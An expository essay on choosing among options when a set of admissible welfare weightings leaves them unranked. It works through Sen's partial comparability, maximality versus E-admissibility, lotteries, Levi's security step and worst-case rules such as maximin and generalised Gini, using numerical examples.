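# Choosing among options that a set of admissible welfare weightings leaves unranked

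## When does a set of weightings leave options unranked?

A common way to compare outcomes that are good for some people and bad for others is to assign each person a number for how well off an outcome would leave them, multiply each number by a weight, and add up the results. The outcome with the highest total ranks first. This method needs exact weights, and economists and philosophers have never agreed on how to set them. Since 1970, economists have therefore studied a looser version, in which the planner (a ministry, a hospital board, or an automated system that serves many users) admits a range of weightings and accepts a comparison only when every weighting in the range supports it. The planner then doesn't have to choose exact weights arbitrarily, but many pairs of options are left unranked, and the planner still has to pick an option.

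### Weighted sums and the missing weights

A welfare number is a number for how good an option is for one person, on that person's own scale. A welfare weight is the factor by which the planner multiplies that number before adding. For n people, the weighted sum of an option x is

w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ(x) is person i's welfare number for x and wᵢ is person i's weight. The weights are non-negative and sum to one.

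The best-known argument for adding numbers in this way is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to other options with stated probabilities. A lottery's welfare number for a person is its expected value, so an even chance of 8 or 2 counts as 5. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) state the theorem roughly as follows in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*. Suppose that every person, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Suppose also that society ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every person does. Then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, with no negative weights, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

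Harsanyi's conditions determine the form of the ranking but not the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds axioms that single out relative utilitarianism, which puts everyone's utilities on a common range before adding them. For anyone who doubts these axioms, the weights remain open. They are hard to settle partly because they depend on the units of utility. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten gives that person ten times the influence unless their weight is divided by ten.

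Exact weights are also hard to measure. *Multiperson utility* (Baucells and Shapley, 2008) shows that they can be derived for a group of n people if n − 1 pairs link everyone without a loop and each pair has a complete ranking of its own. For a town of 10,000 people, that means 9,999 exact comparisons. What people would pay can reveal the strength of their preferences, but *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) notes that a dollar tends to matter less to a rich person than to a poor one, so counting dollars favours the rich.

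In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins concluded that comparisons of welfare between people are purely normative and have no scientific content. An economist who follows Robbins can recommend a policy only if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off (a Pareto improvement), and very few policies do that.

### Sen's proposal

The economist Amartya Sen (1970) observed in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* that the literature had considered only two cases, full comparability of welfare between people and no comparability at all. People often make judgements that require some comparability but not full comparability. Sen set out to develop a continuum of assumptions between the two cases.

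In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) recounts Sen's question of whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Most people would say no at once, without an exact scale for comparing welfare. Suppose, for illustration, that Nero gained 10 and each of a million other Romans lost 1. The fire would be better overall only if one point of Nero's welfare counted for more than 100,000 times as much as one point of anyone else's. A planner may be unsure whether the right ratio is one half, one or three and still be sure that it does not exceed 100,000. Robbins's test does not rank the two outcomes, because Nero would be worse off without the fire.

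Sen's model keeps the weighted sum and treats the weighting as an unknown member of a set W of admissible weightings. W is convex, meaning any mixture of two weightings in W is also in W. The unanimity ranking puts one option above another only if the first has a higher weighted sum under every weighting in W. Two options are unranked when neither is above the other and their weighted sums differ under at least one weighting in W.

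How many pairs of options the planner can rank depends on the size of W. If W contains a single weighting, the planner can rank them all. Danan and colleagues state more generally that a ranking of lotteries that satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness is complete exactly when a single utility function can represent it. They add that society's ranking can be incomplete even if every individual's ranking is complete.

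At the other extreme, W holds every weighting, including those that give one person all the weight. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, shows that the ranking is then Pareto dominance, so one option ranks at least as high as another only if it leaves nobody worse off. Danan requires a sum at least as high under every weighting, whereas under the strict wording above everybody must gain, because a person who breaks even produces a tie under the weighting that counts only that person. Between the extremes, larger sets leave more pairs unranked.

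Pivato argues that rough comparisons of people's welfare are enough to decide whether to move wealth from the very rich to the desperately poor, whether to spend public money on disaster relief, or whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. Rough comparisons leave options unranked when the people concerned live in similar circumstances and the gains and losses are of similar size.

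### Ann, Ben and three options

A planner is comparing three options, X, Y and Z, for two people, Ann and Ben. Ann's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w. The planner admits every w from 1/3 to 2/3, so one point of Ann's welfare may count for between half and twice as much as one point of Ben's. X gives Ann 8 points and Ben 4, so its weighted sum is 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w. The same calculation gives the sums for Y and Z.

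| Option | Ann | Ben | Weighted sum | Sum at w = 1/3 | Sum at w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4w | 5.33 | 6.67 |
| Y | 2 | 10 | 10 − 8w | 7.33 | 4.67 |
| Z | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Every pair is unranked because its order reverses between the two ends of the range. From best to worst, the order is Y, Z, X at w = 1/3 and X, Z, Y at w = 2/3.

If moving from one option to another gives Ann a gain of a and Ben a loss of b, the two weighted sums are equal when wa = (1 − w)b, that is, when w = b/(a + b). The ranking of the pair reverses at this break-even weight. Moving from Z to X, Ann gains 2.5 and Ben loses 1.5, so the break-even weight is 1.5/4, or 3/8. Moving from Y to X, Ann gains 6 and Ben loses 6, so it is 1/2. Moving from Y to Z, Ann gains 3.5 and Ben loses 4.5, so it is 9/16. Two options are unranked whenever their break-even weight falls inside W, and all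 three of these weights lie between 1/3 and 2/3.

If the planner could defend narrowing W to the range from 0.45 to 0.55, X and Y would both rank above Z, because 3/8 and 9/16 would lie outside it. X and Y would still be unranked against each other, because 1/2 would lie inside it. A single weighting of w = 0.6 would rank X first, Z second and Y last.

The range from 1/3 to 2/3 can still rank options that Pareto dominance cannot. For example, an option that gives Ann 8 and Ben nothing is better for Ann than Z by 2.5 and worse for Ben by 5.5, so Pareto dominance cannot rank the two. But the option's weighted sum, 8w, never exceeds 5.33, while Z's is 5.5, so Z ranks higher under every admissible weighting.

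Although W contains infinitely many weightings, the planner needs to check only its corners, w = 1/3 and w = 2/3. The difference between two weighted sums is a linear function of w, so if it is positive at both corners, it is positive everywhere between them.

W has more corners when there are more people. If nobody's weight may exceed twice anybody else's, W is a hexagon for three people, and for n people it has 2ⁿ − 2 corners, which is more than a million for twenty people. The planner can still compare any two options using only two weightings. To test whether one option ranks above another, the planner counts each loser double and each gainer once. This weighting is the corner of W least favourable to the change, so if the gains still exceed the doubled losses, the first option ranks higher under every admissible weighting. Swapping the two options tests the opposite ranking. With more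 than two options, finding which is best under some weighting can require checking weightings in the interior of W.

### Unranked is not the same as equal

X and Z are unranked, but they are not equally good. If they were, any improvement to Z, however slight, would make it better than X. Suppose we raise Z by 0.1 for both people, to (5.6, 5.6). The new option is better than Z under every weighting. But it is better than X at w = 1/3, by 5.6 to 5.33, and worse at w = 2/3, by 5.6 to 6.67, so it is still unranked against X. Z would have to improve by more than 1.17 points for each person to be better than X under every weighting. In fact, every option that gives Ann and Ben the same number, between 5.33 and 6.67, is unranked against X, yet these options are all ranked against one another.

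True equality is much rarer, because two options have equal sums under every w between 1/3 and 2/3 only if Ann's number is the same in both and so is Ben's.

Philosophers call this reasoning the small improvement argument, a name Ruth Chang gave it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, versions of it go back to the 1950s. In Joseph Raz's example, a person must choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one, so the original two careers cannot be equally good.

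Critics dispute what this shows. Some hold that the careers have a definite ranking that the chooser does not know. Others, including John Broome, hold that "better than" is vague, like "bald", and that it is indeterminate whether one career is better than the other, worse, or equally good. Chang argues that the careers stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". The disagreement is about whether the improved career is in fact not better than the other career, or only not clearly better.

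The planner's case is less exposed to these objections because its premises do not rest on intuitions about careers. Once W runs from 1/3 to 2/3, it follows by arithmetic that (5.6, 5.6) is above Z and unranked against X. But the objections still raise the question of what W represents. Pivato distinguishes two readings in the 2009 paper. On the epistemological reading, a true and complete comparison of people's welfare exists, and the gaps in the ranking reflect the planner's ignorance of it. Ann's true weight might be 0.47, in which case Y is better than X and the planner does not know it. On the metaphysical reading, no such comparison exists, and asking for one is meaningless in the cases that the ranking leaves open.

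A set can also represent disagreement. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) use a set of evaluation functions that differ in how strongly they penalize inequality. They interpret the set as reflecting disagreement within society, such as that over climate policy or a pandemic.

The planner's next step depends on which reading applies. Ignorance is a reason to collect evidence that might narrow W, and disagreement is a reason to consult people further, but evidence won't help if there is no correct weighting to find. The ranking is the same under all three readings. In a Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) described comparisons between people as often resting on "the intersection of different points of view", and argued that even partial comparisons can make a major difference to social judgements.

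### Choosing without a complete ranking

A menu is the set of options available in one choice. A choice rule returns, for each menu, the option or options that the planner may choose. With a single weighting, the planner chooses an option with the highest weighted sum. With a weight set, the ranking may remove some options from a menu and still leave several. It removes Z from a menu of Z and (5.6, 5.6), but removes nothing from the menu of X, Y and Z. In Sen's terms, X, Y and Z are each maximal, because neither of the other two is better, but none is optimal, because none is at least as good as both of the others.

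The planner has to choose even when the weightings leave the options unranked. If Ann and Ben can have X, Y or Z, then leaving matters as they are is either one of these options or a fourth with its own welfare numbers. The planner still has to choose even if the gaps in the ranking are appropriate. Pivato cites Bernard Williams, Isaac Levi and Sen for the view that a complete order may be neither possible nor necessary, given how many factors and conflicting values go into welfare, but accepts that a decision maker needs a complete ranking to obtain unambiguous solutions.

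Danan describes a conflict between two aims. Completeness lets a ranking guide every decision. Independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion never changes their order, keeps the guidance coherent. Danan proves that, once individuals may have gaps in their own preferences, no method of deriving society's ranking from theirs can secure both aims and also meet three conditions: it treats two options as equal whenever every person does, it compares them using only people's utilities for those two, and it does not treat all options as equal in every case. The suggested remedy has two stages. The planner first consults the coherent but incomplete ranking and, where that gives no answer, uses a second one that is complete but less coherent. The second stage needs its own principle, since W alone does not supply one.

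A coin flip between X and Y is also unranked against both of them. It has welfare numbers of 5 for Ann and 7 for Ben, so its weighted sum is 7 − 2w. At w = 1/3 this is 6.33, which is better than X and worse than Y. At w = 2/3 it is 5.67, which is worse than X and better than Y. The same holds for a lottery with any other odds, because its sum always lies between those of X and Y. Adding lotteries to the menu therefore gives the planner more options, but none that is ranked against X or Y.

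## Is it enough that no other option is better under every weighting?

The rule economists call maximality permits an option unless some other option on the menu is better under every admissible weighting. A stricter rule, E-admissibility (the "E" stands for "expectation"), permits an option only if it is best under at least one admissible weighting. In the case of Ann and Ben, both rules permit X and Y, but only maximality permits Z.

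### Two definitions

Most of the work on these rules belongs to the theory of imprecise probability, which studies people who hold a set of probability distributions about an uncertain future. In that theory, an option has a payoff in each possible state of the world and a distribution weights the states, whereas the planner's options have a welfare number for each person and a weighting weights the people. The algebra is the same because probabilities and welfare weights are both non-negative and sum to one. That alone doesn't show that the same reasons for choosing a rule apply in both cases.

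Let S(x, w) be the weighted sum of option x under weighting w. Maximality permits x if, for every other option y on the menu, there is a weighting w in W with S(x, w) ≥ S(y, w). E-admissibility permits x if there is a weighting w in W with S(x, w) ≥ S(y, w) for every other option y on the menu. The formulas for the two rules in *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock 2020) also differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". E-admissibility requires the same weighting for every comparison, while maximality allows a different one for each. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, and the two rules permit the same options on any menu of two.

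Z scores at least as high as X when w is 3/8 or less, and at least as high as Y when w is 9/16 or more. W contains weightings of both kinds, so neither X nor Y is better than Z under every weighting, and maximality permits Z. But no w meets both conditions, so Z is not best under any weighting, and E-admissibility rejects it. X and Y both score 6 at w = 1/2. X scores more than 6 above that and Y scores more than 6 below it, so at least one of them always scores 6 or more, while Z scores 5.5.

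The disagreement arises only when W is wide. On the narrower range from 0.45 to 0.55, X and Y both rank above Z, so maximality rejects Z too.

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, attributes maximality to Amartya Sen and Hans Herzberger, and to Peter Walley, whose 1991 book applied it to sets of probabilities. Levi, a philosopher, had proposed E-admissibility in the 1970s. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, find a precursor in the statistician L. J. Savage's work on groups that decide cooperatively. Savage's work is closer to the planner's problem than most of the later literature.

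Walley's own version of maximality also rules out an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This rules out no further options for Ann and Ben, because both always have a positive weight.

### The case for maximality

Sen distinguished maximal from optimal options in a 1997 article on maximization and applies the distinction to ethics in *Reason and Justice* (Sen 2016). He holds that reasoning about a choice can be complete without finding an optimal option, one at least as good as every other.

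In Sen's example, a man named Ashraf can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. However carefully he reasons, Ashraf may be unable to judge either attack worse or to judge them equally bad. He can still rank other pairs, since losing Nineveh is plainly less bad than losing all of Syria. Either choice is then reasonable, because neither is worse than the other.

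Sen calls a gap in a ranking "assertive" if complete reasoning would leave it in place, and "tentative" if more information or reflection might close it. A tentative gap does not excuse anyone from choosing. In the fable, Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better, but it should have eaten either one.

These arguments refute the requirement to choose a best option, but they don't show whether maximality or E-admissibility is correct. Ashraf has two options, and the rules agree on a menu of two. Sen also describes a menu of three, but two of its options are each better than the third, so both rules reject the third. Z is a harder case because no single rival is better than it.

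Walley's theory provides a further defence of Z. Troffaes (2018) explains in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* that, for Walley, preferring one option to another means being willing to pay something, however little, to have it instead. The planner would not pay to replace Z with X, because that exchange loses 0.17 at w = 1/3, or with Y, because that exchange loses 0.83 at w = 2/3. A planner who rejects Z therefore cannot name a better option.

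Z also has some appeal as a compromise. If one official is sure that w is 1/3 and another is sure that it is 2/3, each ranks Z second and the other's favourite last.

### Levi's objection

Levi replies that comparing options two at a time ignores information the planner has. In one of Levi's examples, there are two possible states, and the probability of the first may be anything from 0 to 1. Gamble G1 pays $55 in one state and loses $45 in the other, gamble G2 does the reverse, and option R pays nothing. Every pair is unranked. But the expected payoffs of G1 and G2 always add up to $10, so one of them is always at least $5, and R is never best.

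If each gamble instead wins $45 or loses $55, every pair is still unranked. But the two gambles' expected payoffs now add up to a loss of $10, so R is best when the two states are equally likely. E-admissibility rejects R on the original payoffs and permits it on the new ones. Maximality permits all three options in both cases.

The same happens with Ann and Ben if we replace Z with an option that gives each of them the same number c. For any c between 5.33 and 6.67, the new option is unranked against both X and Y, so maximality, which compares options only in pairs, permits it. E-admissibility permits it only if c is at least 6. At c = 6.2, for example, it is the best of the three for every w from 0.475 to 0.55.

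Levi also points out that the maximal options are exactly those that come first in at least one complete ranking consistent with the pairwise verdicts. For Ann and Ben, one such ranking puts Z above both X and Y, although no weighting does. Maximality therefore suits someone like Ashraf, who has pairwise judgements and no weightings behind them. A planner who derived the ranking from W can also use the weightings themselves.

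A principle of neutrality supports the same conclusion. According to Stewart's *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier*, suspending judgement between rival ways of evaluating options means keeping what they agree on and adding nothing that they dispute. Z is not the option to choose under any weighting in W, including all the compromises between the extremes.

A defender of maximality can answer that the weightings agree on rejecting Z but not on what should replace it. Each official would rather have Z than the other's favourite. This answer has some force if W represents people who must settle on an option they can all accept.

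The case for choosing Z is much weaker if W represents ignorance of a true weight. Suppose the planner assigns probabilities to the values of w. Because weighted sums are linear in w, an option's expected sum equals its sum at the average value of w, which lies in W. X or Y would therefore have a higher expected sum than Z whatever the probabilities were. The planner has a reason to take Z only if they care about something other than the expected sum, such as how low the sum could turn out to be.

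### What lotteries change

The defence of Z as a compromise fails when the planner can choose by lot. A lottery that selects X with probability 2/3 and Y with probability 1/3 gives Ann an expected (2/3 × 8) + (1/3 × 2) = 6 and Ben an expected (2/3 × 4) + (1/3 × 10) = 6, while Z gives each of them 5.5. Any probability of X between 7/12 and 3/4 is better than Z for both people, and any probability between 5/12 and 11/12, including a fair coin's 1/2, gives a higher weighted sum than Z under every admissible weighting.

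Once such lotteries are available, maximality also rejects Z, because one of them is better than Z under every weighting. Both rules permit X, Y and all the lotteries between them, since at w = 1/2 these all score 6, the highest score of any option.

The number 6 is an expectation. After the draw, either Ann has 8 and Ben has 4, or Ann has 2 and Ben has 10. A planner who cares about equality in the final outcome might still prefer Z, even though it is worse in expectation for both of them.

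Troffaes makes the same argument against maximality while comparing several rules on one menu of six decisions. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70. Decision 1 gives 4 for heads and 0 for tails, decision 2 gives 0 and 4, decision 3 gives 3 and 2, decision 4 gives 0.5 and 3, decision 5 gives 2.35 either way, and decision 6 gives 4.1 and −0.3. The table shows the results alongside those for Ann and Ben.

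| Rule | Permitted in Troffaes's example | Permitted from X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance: reject an option if its highest sum is below another option's lowest | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | X, Y, Z |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 | X, Y, Z |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 | X, Y |
| Pick the highest of the lowest sums (the worst-case rule) | 5 | Z |
| Pick the highest of the highest sums | 2 | Y |

Decision 5 corresponds to Z. It is never the best of the six, and a lottery that selects decision 2 with probability 0.2 and decision 3 with probability 0.8 yields 2.4 on average, whichever way the coin lands. Troffaes proves that the pattern in the table holds generally. Interval dominance permits every option that maximality permits, and maximality permits every E-admissible option. The option whose lowest sum is highest is always maximal but need not be E-admissible.

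No lottery can be better than an E-admissible option under every weighting, as this one is better than decision 5. Under a weighting that makes the option best, a lottery's sum is an average of sums that are no higher than the option's.

Schervish and colleagues prove the converse for suitable weight sets. Suppose W is convex and closed, meaning it includes its boundary, as the range from 1/3 to 2/3 does when both ends count. If an option is not the best on the menu under any weighting in W, then some lottery over the menu's E-admissible options has a higher sum than that option under every weighting in W. The two rules therefore permit the same options on a closed menu that contains every lottery over its own options, as Walley had already shown. The rules also permit the same options if W is convex and open, meaning it includes none of its boundary, provided the menu consists of finitely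 many options and the lotteries over them.

Levi says that Walley seems to think it reasonable to assume that menus are closed under lotteries, which would leave little to dispute. In Levi's view such menus are the exception, and if every lottery were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. Whether lotteries are available can depend on the planner's powers. A hospital can allocate scarce places on a treatment programme by lot, but a finance ministry may have no authority to settle a tax reform that way. Where lotteries are unavailable, the planner still has to decide whether Z is acceptable.

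### Weight sets with gaps or missing edges

If W is not convex, the two rules can differ even when every lottery is available. Suppose the planner admits only the two officials' weightings, w = 1/3 and w = 2/3. A fair coin flip between X and Y scores less than Y at w = 1/3 and less than X at w = 2/3, so it is best at neither weighting and E-admissibility rejects it. But no other lottery over X and Y does better than the coin flip at both weightings, so maximality permits it.

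Levi requires convexity. His reason, Stewart reports, is that a mixture of two views represents a compromise between them, and someone who suspends judgement between the views should keep the compromises open too. Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues later dropped the requirement. A planner who follows them cannot rely on lotteries to make the two rules agree.

A convex set that includes only part of its boundary causes a subtler problem. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can read as three people with weights a, b and c. Option F gives everyone 0.2. Option G gives the first person 1 and the others nothing. Option H gives the three people −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2. In the weight set, a is at most 1/3 and b is at most 2a, except that b must be less than 2a when a is 0.2 or less.

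H's weighted sum is 0.2 − 2a + b. When a is 0.2 or less, b is below 2a, so H scores less than F. When a is above 0.2, H scores at most 0.2, while G scores a, which is higher. H is therefore never best.

Yet no lottery over F and G beats H under every weighting. When a is below 0.2, any lottery with a chance of G scores below 0.2, while H can score as close to 0.2 as one likes. When a is above 0.2 and b equals 2a, F on its own only ties with H. So H is maximal but not E-admissible, even when the menu includes every lottery.

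If we add the single weighting a = 0.2, b = 0.4, c = 0.4 to the set, all three options score 0.2 under it, and H becomes E-admissible. The same options are maximal with or without the extra weighting. Schervish and colleagues conclude that E-admissibility can distinguish weight sets that pairwise comparisons cannot.

The example looks contrived, and most planners can ignore it. A limit such as "nobody counts for more than twice anybody else" produces a closed set of weightings, and "everybody counts for less than twice anybody else" produces an open one. The problem arises only when the two kinds of limit are mixed or there are infinitely many options. Schervish and colleagues show that an open set is not enough to prevent it in the infinite case.

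### Two axioms that conflict

De Bock characterizes both rules by conditions on choices alone, without first assuming that any set of weightings exists. De Bock interprets rejecting an option from a menu as being convinced that the menu contains something better, even if one cannot say which option it is.

Both rules are Archimedean in De Bock's sense, which combines several requirements. Only the differences between options matter, so adding the same numbers to every option changes nothing. A sure gain for everyone is an improvement, and improvements remain improvements when the planner scales them up or adds them together. If one option is better than another, it must still be better after everyone's welfare under it falls by the same, small enough amount.

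One further axiom produces each rule:

- **Binariness** gives maximality. The planner may choose an option from a menu exactly when the planner may choose it against each rival taken alone.
- **Mixing** gives E-admissibility. If the planner would reject an option once mixtures of its rivals joined the menu, the planner must reject it without them too.

The axioms conflict over Z. The planner may choose Z when the only alternative is X, and also when it is Y, so binariness permits choosing Z from all three. The planner would reject Z if the lottery worth 6 to each person were available, so mixing requires rejecting Z even without the lottery. De Bock proves that a rule of this kind can satisfy both axioms only if it maximizes the weighted sum under a single weighting. With two or more weightings, maximality and E-admissibility always differ on some finite menu.

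X, Y and Z suggest how to build a counterexample with three options. The first has a weighted sum that differs between two of the weightings. The second is its mirror image, so that an even lottery over the two gives everyone the same expected welfare. The third is a safe option that gives everyone slightly less than that. The safe option is unranked against each of the other two, but under every weighting at least one of them beats it.

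The choice between the rules is therefore a choice between two axioms, mixing and binariness. Someone who thinks a lottery counts against Z only when it is on offer will give up mixing. Accepting Levi's argument about lost information means giving up binariness instead, and with it some regularity in how choices change as options are added to or removed from the menu.

### Finding the permitted options

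Linear programming can apply either rule. It finds the highest or lowest value of a linear expression subject to linear limits, and here the unknowns are the people's weights.

To test an option for maximality, the planner finds, for each rival, the lowest value over W of the rival's sum minus the option's. The option fails if that value is above zero for any rival. Testing all n options takes n² − n programs. To test an option x for E-admissibility, the planner looks for a single weighting w in W that satisfies S(x, w) ≥ S(y, w) for every rival y. Z fails this test because no w between 1/3 and 2/3 satisfies both 4 + 4w ≤ 5.5 and 10 − 8w ≤ 5.5.

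By Troffaes's count, testing n options for E-admissibility takes n linear programs, each with about n extra constraints. For 50 options, that is 50 programs, compared with 2,450 for maximality. But maximality is easier to check when W has a simple shape. For example, if nobody may count for more than twice anybody else, the planner can compare any two options by giving the losers double weight, without a linear program. This method doesn't work for E-admissibility. Interval dominance needs only each option's highest and lowest weighted sum, so Troffaes suggests using it first to remove options that both maximality and E-admissibility would rule out.

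Some planners have no explicit limits on the weights, only a record of earlier decisions. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) show how to apply E-admissibility to such a record in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*. Each entry lists options that the planner rejected from some menu. A weighting is consistent with the record if, for every rejected option, it gives a strictly higher sum to some option that the planner kept from the same menu.

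Suppose the planner once rejected (6.2, 6.2) from a menu that also held X and Y. X scores more than 6.2 only if w is above 0.55, and Y only if w is below 0.475. The rejection therefore rules out every weight from 0.475 to 0.55 inclusive and splits W into two pieces, each missing the end point next to the gap. So an ordinary record of choices can leave a weight set with gaps and missing end points. The algorithm of Decadt and colleagues searches each piece separately for a suitable weighting and permits an option if it finds one in either piece. Each further rejection of this kind can multiply the number of pieces to search.

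### Levi's second step

Both rules usually leave several options, and Levi allows the planner to use a further value to choose among them. Levi's usual example is security, an option's lowest sum across the weightings in W. The planner first removes the options that are not E-admissible, and then takes the remaining option with the highest security.

For Ann and Ben, E-admissibility leaves X and Y. Security then selects X, because its lowest sum is 5.33 and Y's is 4.67. Z has a higher lowest sum, 5.5, but E-admissibility has already removed it. If the planner had started with maximality, security would have selected Z. The choice of first step can therefore settle the outcome. The same happens if the planner's second value is equality. The planner would choose X after E-admissibility, because the gap between Ann and Ben is 4 points under X and 8 under Y, but would choose Z after maximality.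 If lotteries are available, security selects the same one after either rule. That lottery gives X a probability of 2/3, and its sum is 6 under every weighting.

Levi allows planners to use other values in place of security, which can mean either the lowest expected payoff or the worst single outcome. Levi also does not regard the second step as pessimism. The planner has not concluded that the least favourable weighting is the right one, and turns to security only after using the weightings to rule out as many options as possible.

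The second step makes choices depend heavily on the menu. When only X and Z are available, both are E-admissible, and the planner chooses Z for its security. When Y is added, the planner switches to X. Levi accepts this as a consequence of having many admissible rankings and no overall one. In a 1980 book, Levi allowed maximality in certain special cases, but withdrew the exception after criticism from Seidenfeld. Levi has since held that no second value may bring back an option that is never best.

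## What follows from judging each option by its least favourable weighting?

Under the worst-case rule, the planner scores each option by its lowest weighted sum over W and chooses the option with the highest score. That option is Z, which scores 5.5, against 5.33 for X and 4.67 for Y. Levi lets a planner make this comparison only after removing every option that is not best under any weighting in W.

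Each weighted sum is a weighted mean, so this way of scoring is called "min-of-means" in the literature, including in Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. The rule gives every option a number, so it ranks every pair. It also preserves the unanimity ranking, because if one option has a higher sum than another under every weighting, its lowest sum is higher too, as long as W includes its boundary.

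Under this rule, the planner gives up an equal distribution only for an option that the unanimity ranking already places higher. An option that gives everybody the same number c scores exactly c, and any other option scores more than c only if its weighted sum is above c under every weighting in W. The planner chooses Z even though X has a higher weighted sum for every w above 3/8, which is seven-eighths of the range from 1/3 to 2/3.

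### From the average to the worst-off person

If W contains only one weighting, the worst-case rule scores each option by its weighted sum of welfare. If W contains every weighting, the rule scores each option by the welfare of its worst-off person, because a weighted mean cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives that number.

Economists call this second case maximin and associate it with the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defended the difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. As Mongin and Pivato (2021) explain in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, Rawls compared people's income, wealth and other all-purpose resources, not their welfare. Economists adapted maximin to apply it to welfare numbers.

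Suppose W lies between these extremes and contains every weighting of the form

(1 − e) × equal weights + e × q,

where e is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and q may be any weighting at all. An option's weighted sum is then (1 − e) times its average welfare number plus e times its weighted sum under q. Only the second part depends on q, and it is lowest when q puts all the weight on the worst-off person. The score is therefore

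(1 − e) × average + e × minimum.

For two people, this set runs from w = (1 − e)/2 to w = (1 + e)/2, so e = 1/3 gives weights from 1/3 to 2/3. X has an average of 6 and a minimum of 4, so the formula gives (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 4) = 5.33, as before. Y has the same average and a minimum of 2, and Z's average and minimum are both 5.5.

X's average is 0.5 higher than Z's, and its minimum is 1.5 lower. If the minimum gets weight e and the average gets weight 1 − e, X beats Z when 0.5(1 − e) > 1.5e, or e < 1/4. If the options are judged by the minimum alone and W runs from a to 1 − a, the choice changes from Z to X as a rises past 0.375. Y scores 2 + 8a and X scores 4 + 4a, so Y never wins outright and ties with X only at a = 1/2, where W contains only equal weights.

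Mongin and Pivato prove a general version of this pattern. They call one scoring rule at least as egalitarian as another if it prefers an equal distribution wherever the other does. One worst-case rule is at least as egalitarian as another exactly when its weight set contains the other's. Widening W can therefore move the planner only towards equal distributions.

### Other limits on the weights

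With more than two people, W can have many shapes, and two of them give scores that economists already use.

Suppose the weights sum to 1 and nobody's weight may exceed 1/k, for some whole number k. The weighted sum is lowest when the k worst-off people each get a weight of 1/k, because shifting weight from any of them to someone better off would raise it. An option's score is therefore the average welfare of its k worst-off people. With 1,000 people and a cap of 1/100, it is the average welfare of the worst-off tenth.

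Now suppose W contains every assignment of one fixed list of weights to people, along with all mixtures of those assignments. The lowest sum gives the largest weight to the worst-off person, the second largest to the next, and so on, because giving a better-off person the larger of two weights would raise the sum. A mixture's sum is an average of the sums from the assignments, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Mongin and Pivato identify the result as the generalised Gini rule, which John Weymark introduced in 1981. With weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 for three people, the score equals the average multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality. A cap of 1/k is the special case in which the list holds k weights of 1/k and the rest are zero.

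The table applies six limits to three people whose welfare numbers are 2, 4 and 12.

| Weight set | Weights that give the lowest sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6 |
| Nobody counts for more than twice anybody else | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 4.8 |
| Two-thirds equal weights, one-third any weights (e = 1/3) | 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | 4.67 |
| All reorderings of 5/9, 3/9, 1/9, and their mixtures | 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | 3.78 |
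| Nobody's weight exceeds 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 3 |
| Every weighting | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |

For Ann and Ben, the rule that nobody counts for more than twice anybody else, e = 1/3, a cap of 2/3, and the reorderings of the list 2/3, 1/3 all produce the same range. The ranges differ only in larger groups, where the differences matter a great deal.

### What the rule assumes

Mongin and Pivato adapt six axioms for the worst-case rule from the decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who devised them in 1989 for people unsure of the probabilities they face. Three are standard: the ranking is complete and transitive, it has no jumps, and it improves when everyone gains. The other three carry more of the argument:

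- Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive factor changes nothing.
- Adding the same amount to everyone's numbers changes nothing.
- If two distributions are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The last axiom expresses an aversion to inequality, because mixing tends to smooth out differences. Mongin and Pivato admit that the other two are "not entirely innocent". If what matters is whether anyone falls below some absolute level of hardship, adding a large amount to everyone might reasonably change which of two distributions seems better.

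A different family of rules violates that second axiom. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) uses power means, which raise the numbers to a power, average them and undo the power. As the exponent falls, a power mean also moves from the average towards the minimum. The geometric mean, one member of the family, ranks X (5.66) above Z (5.5). If everyone were 3 points worse off under both options, it would rank Z (2.5) above X (2.24). The worst-case rule selects Z in both cases.

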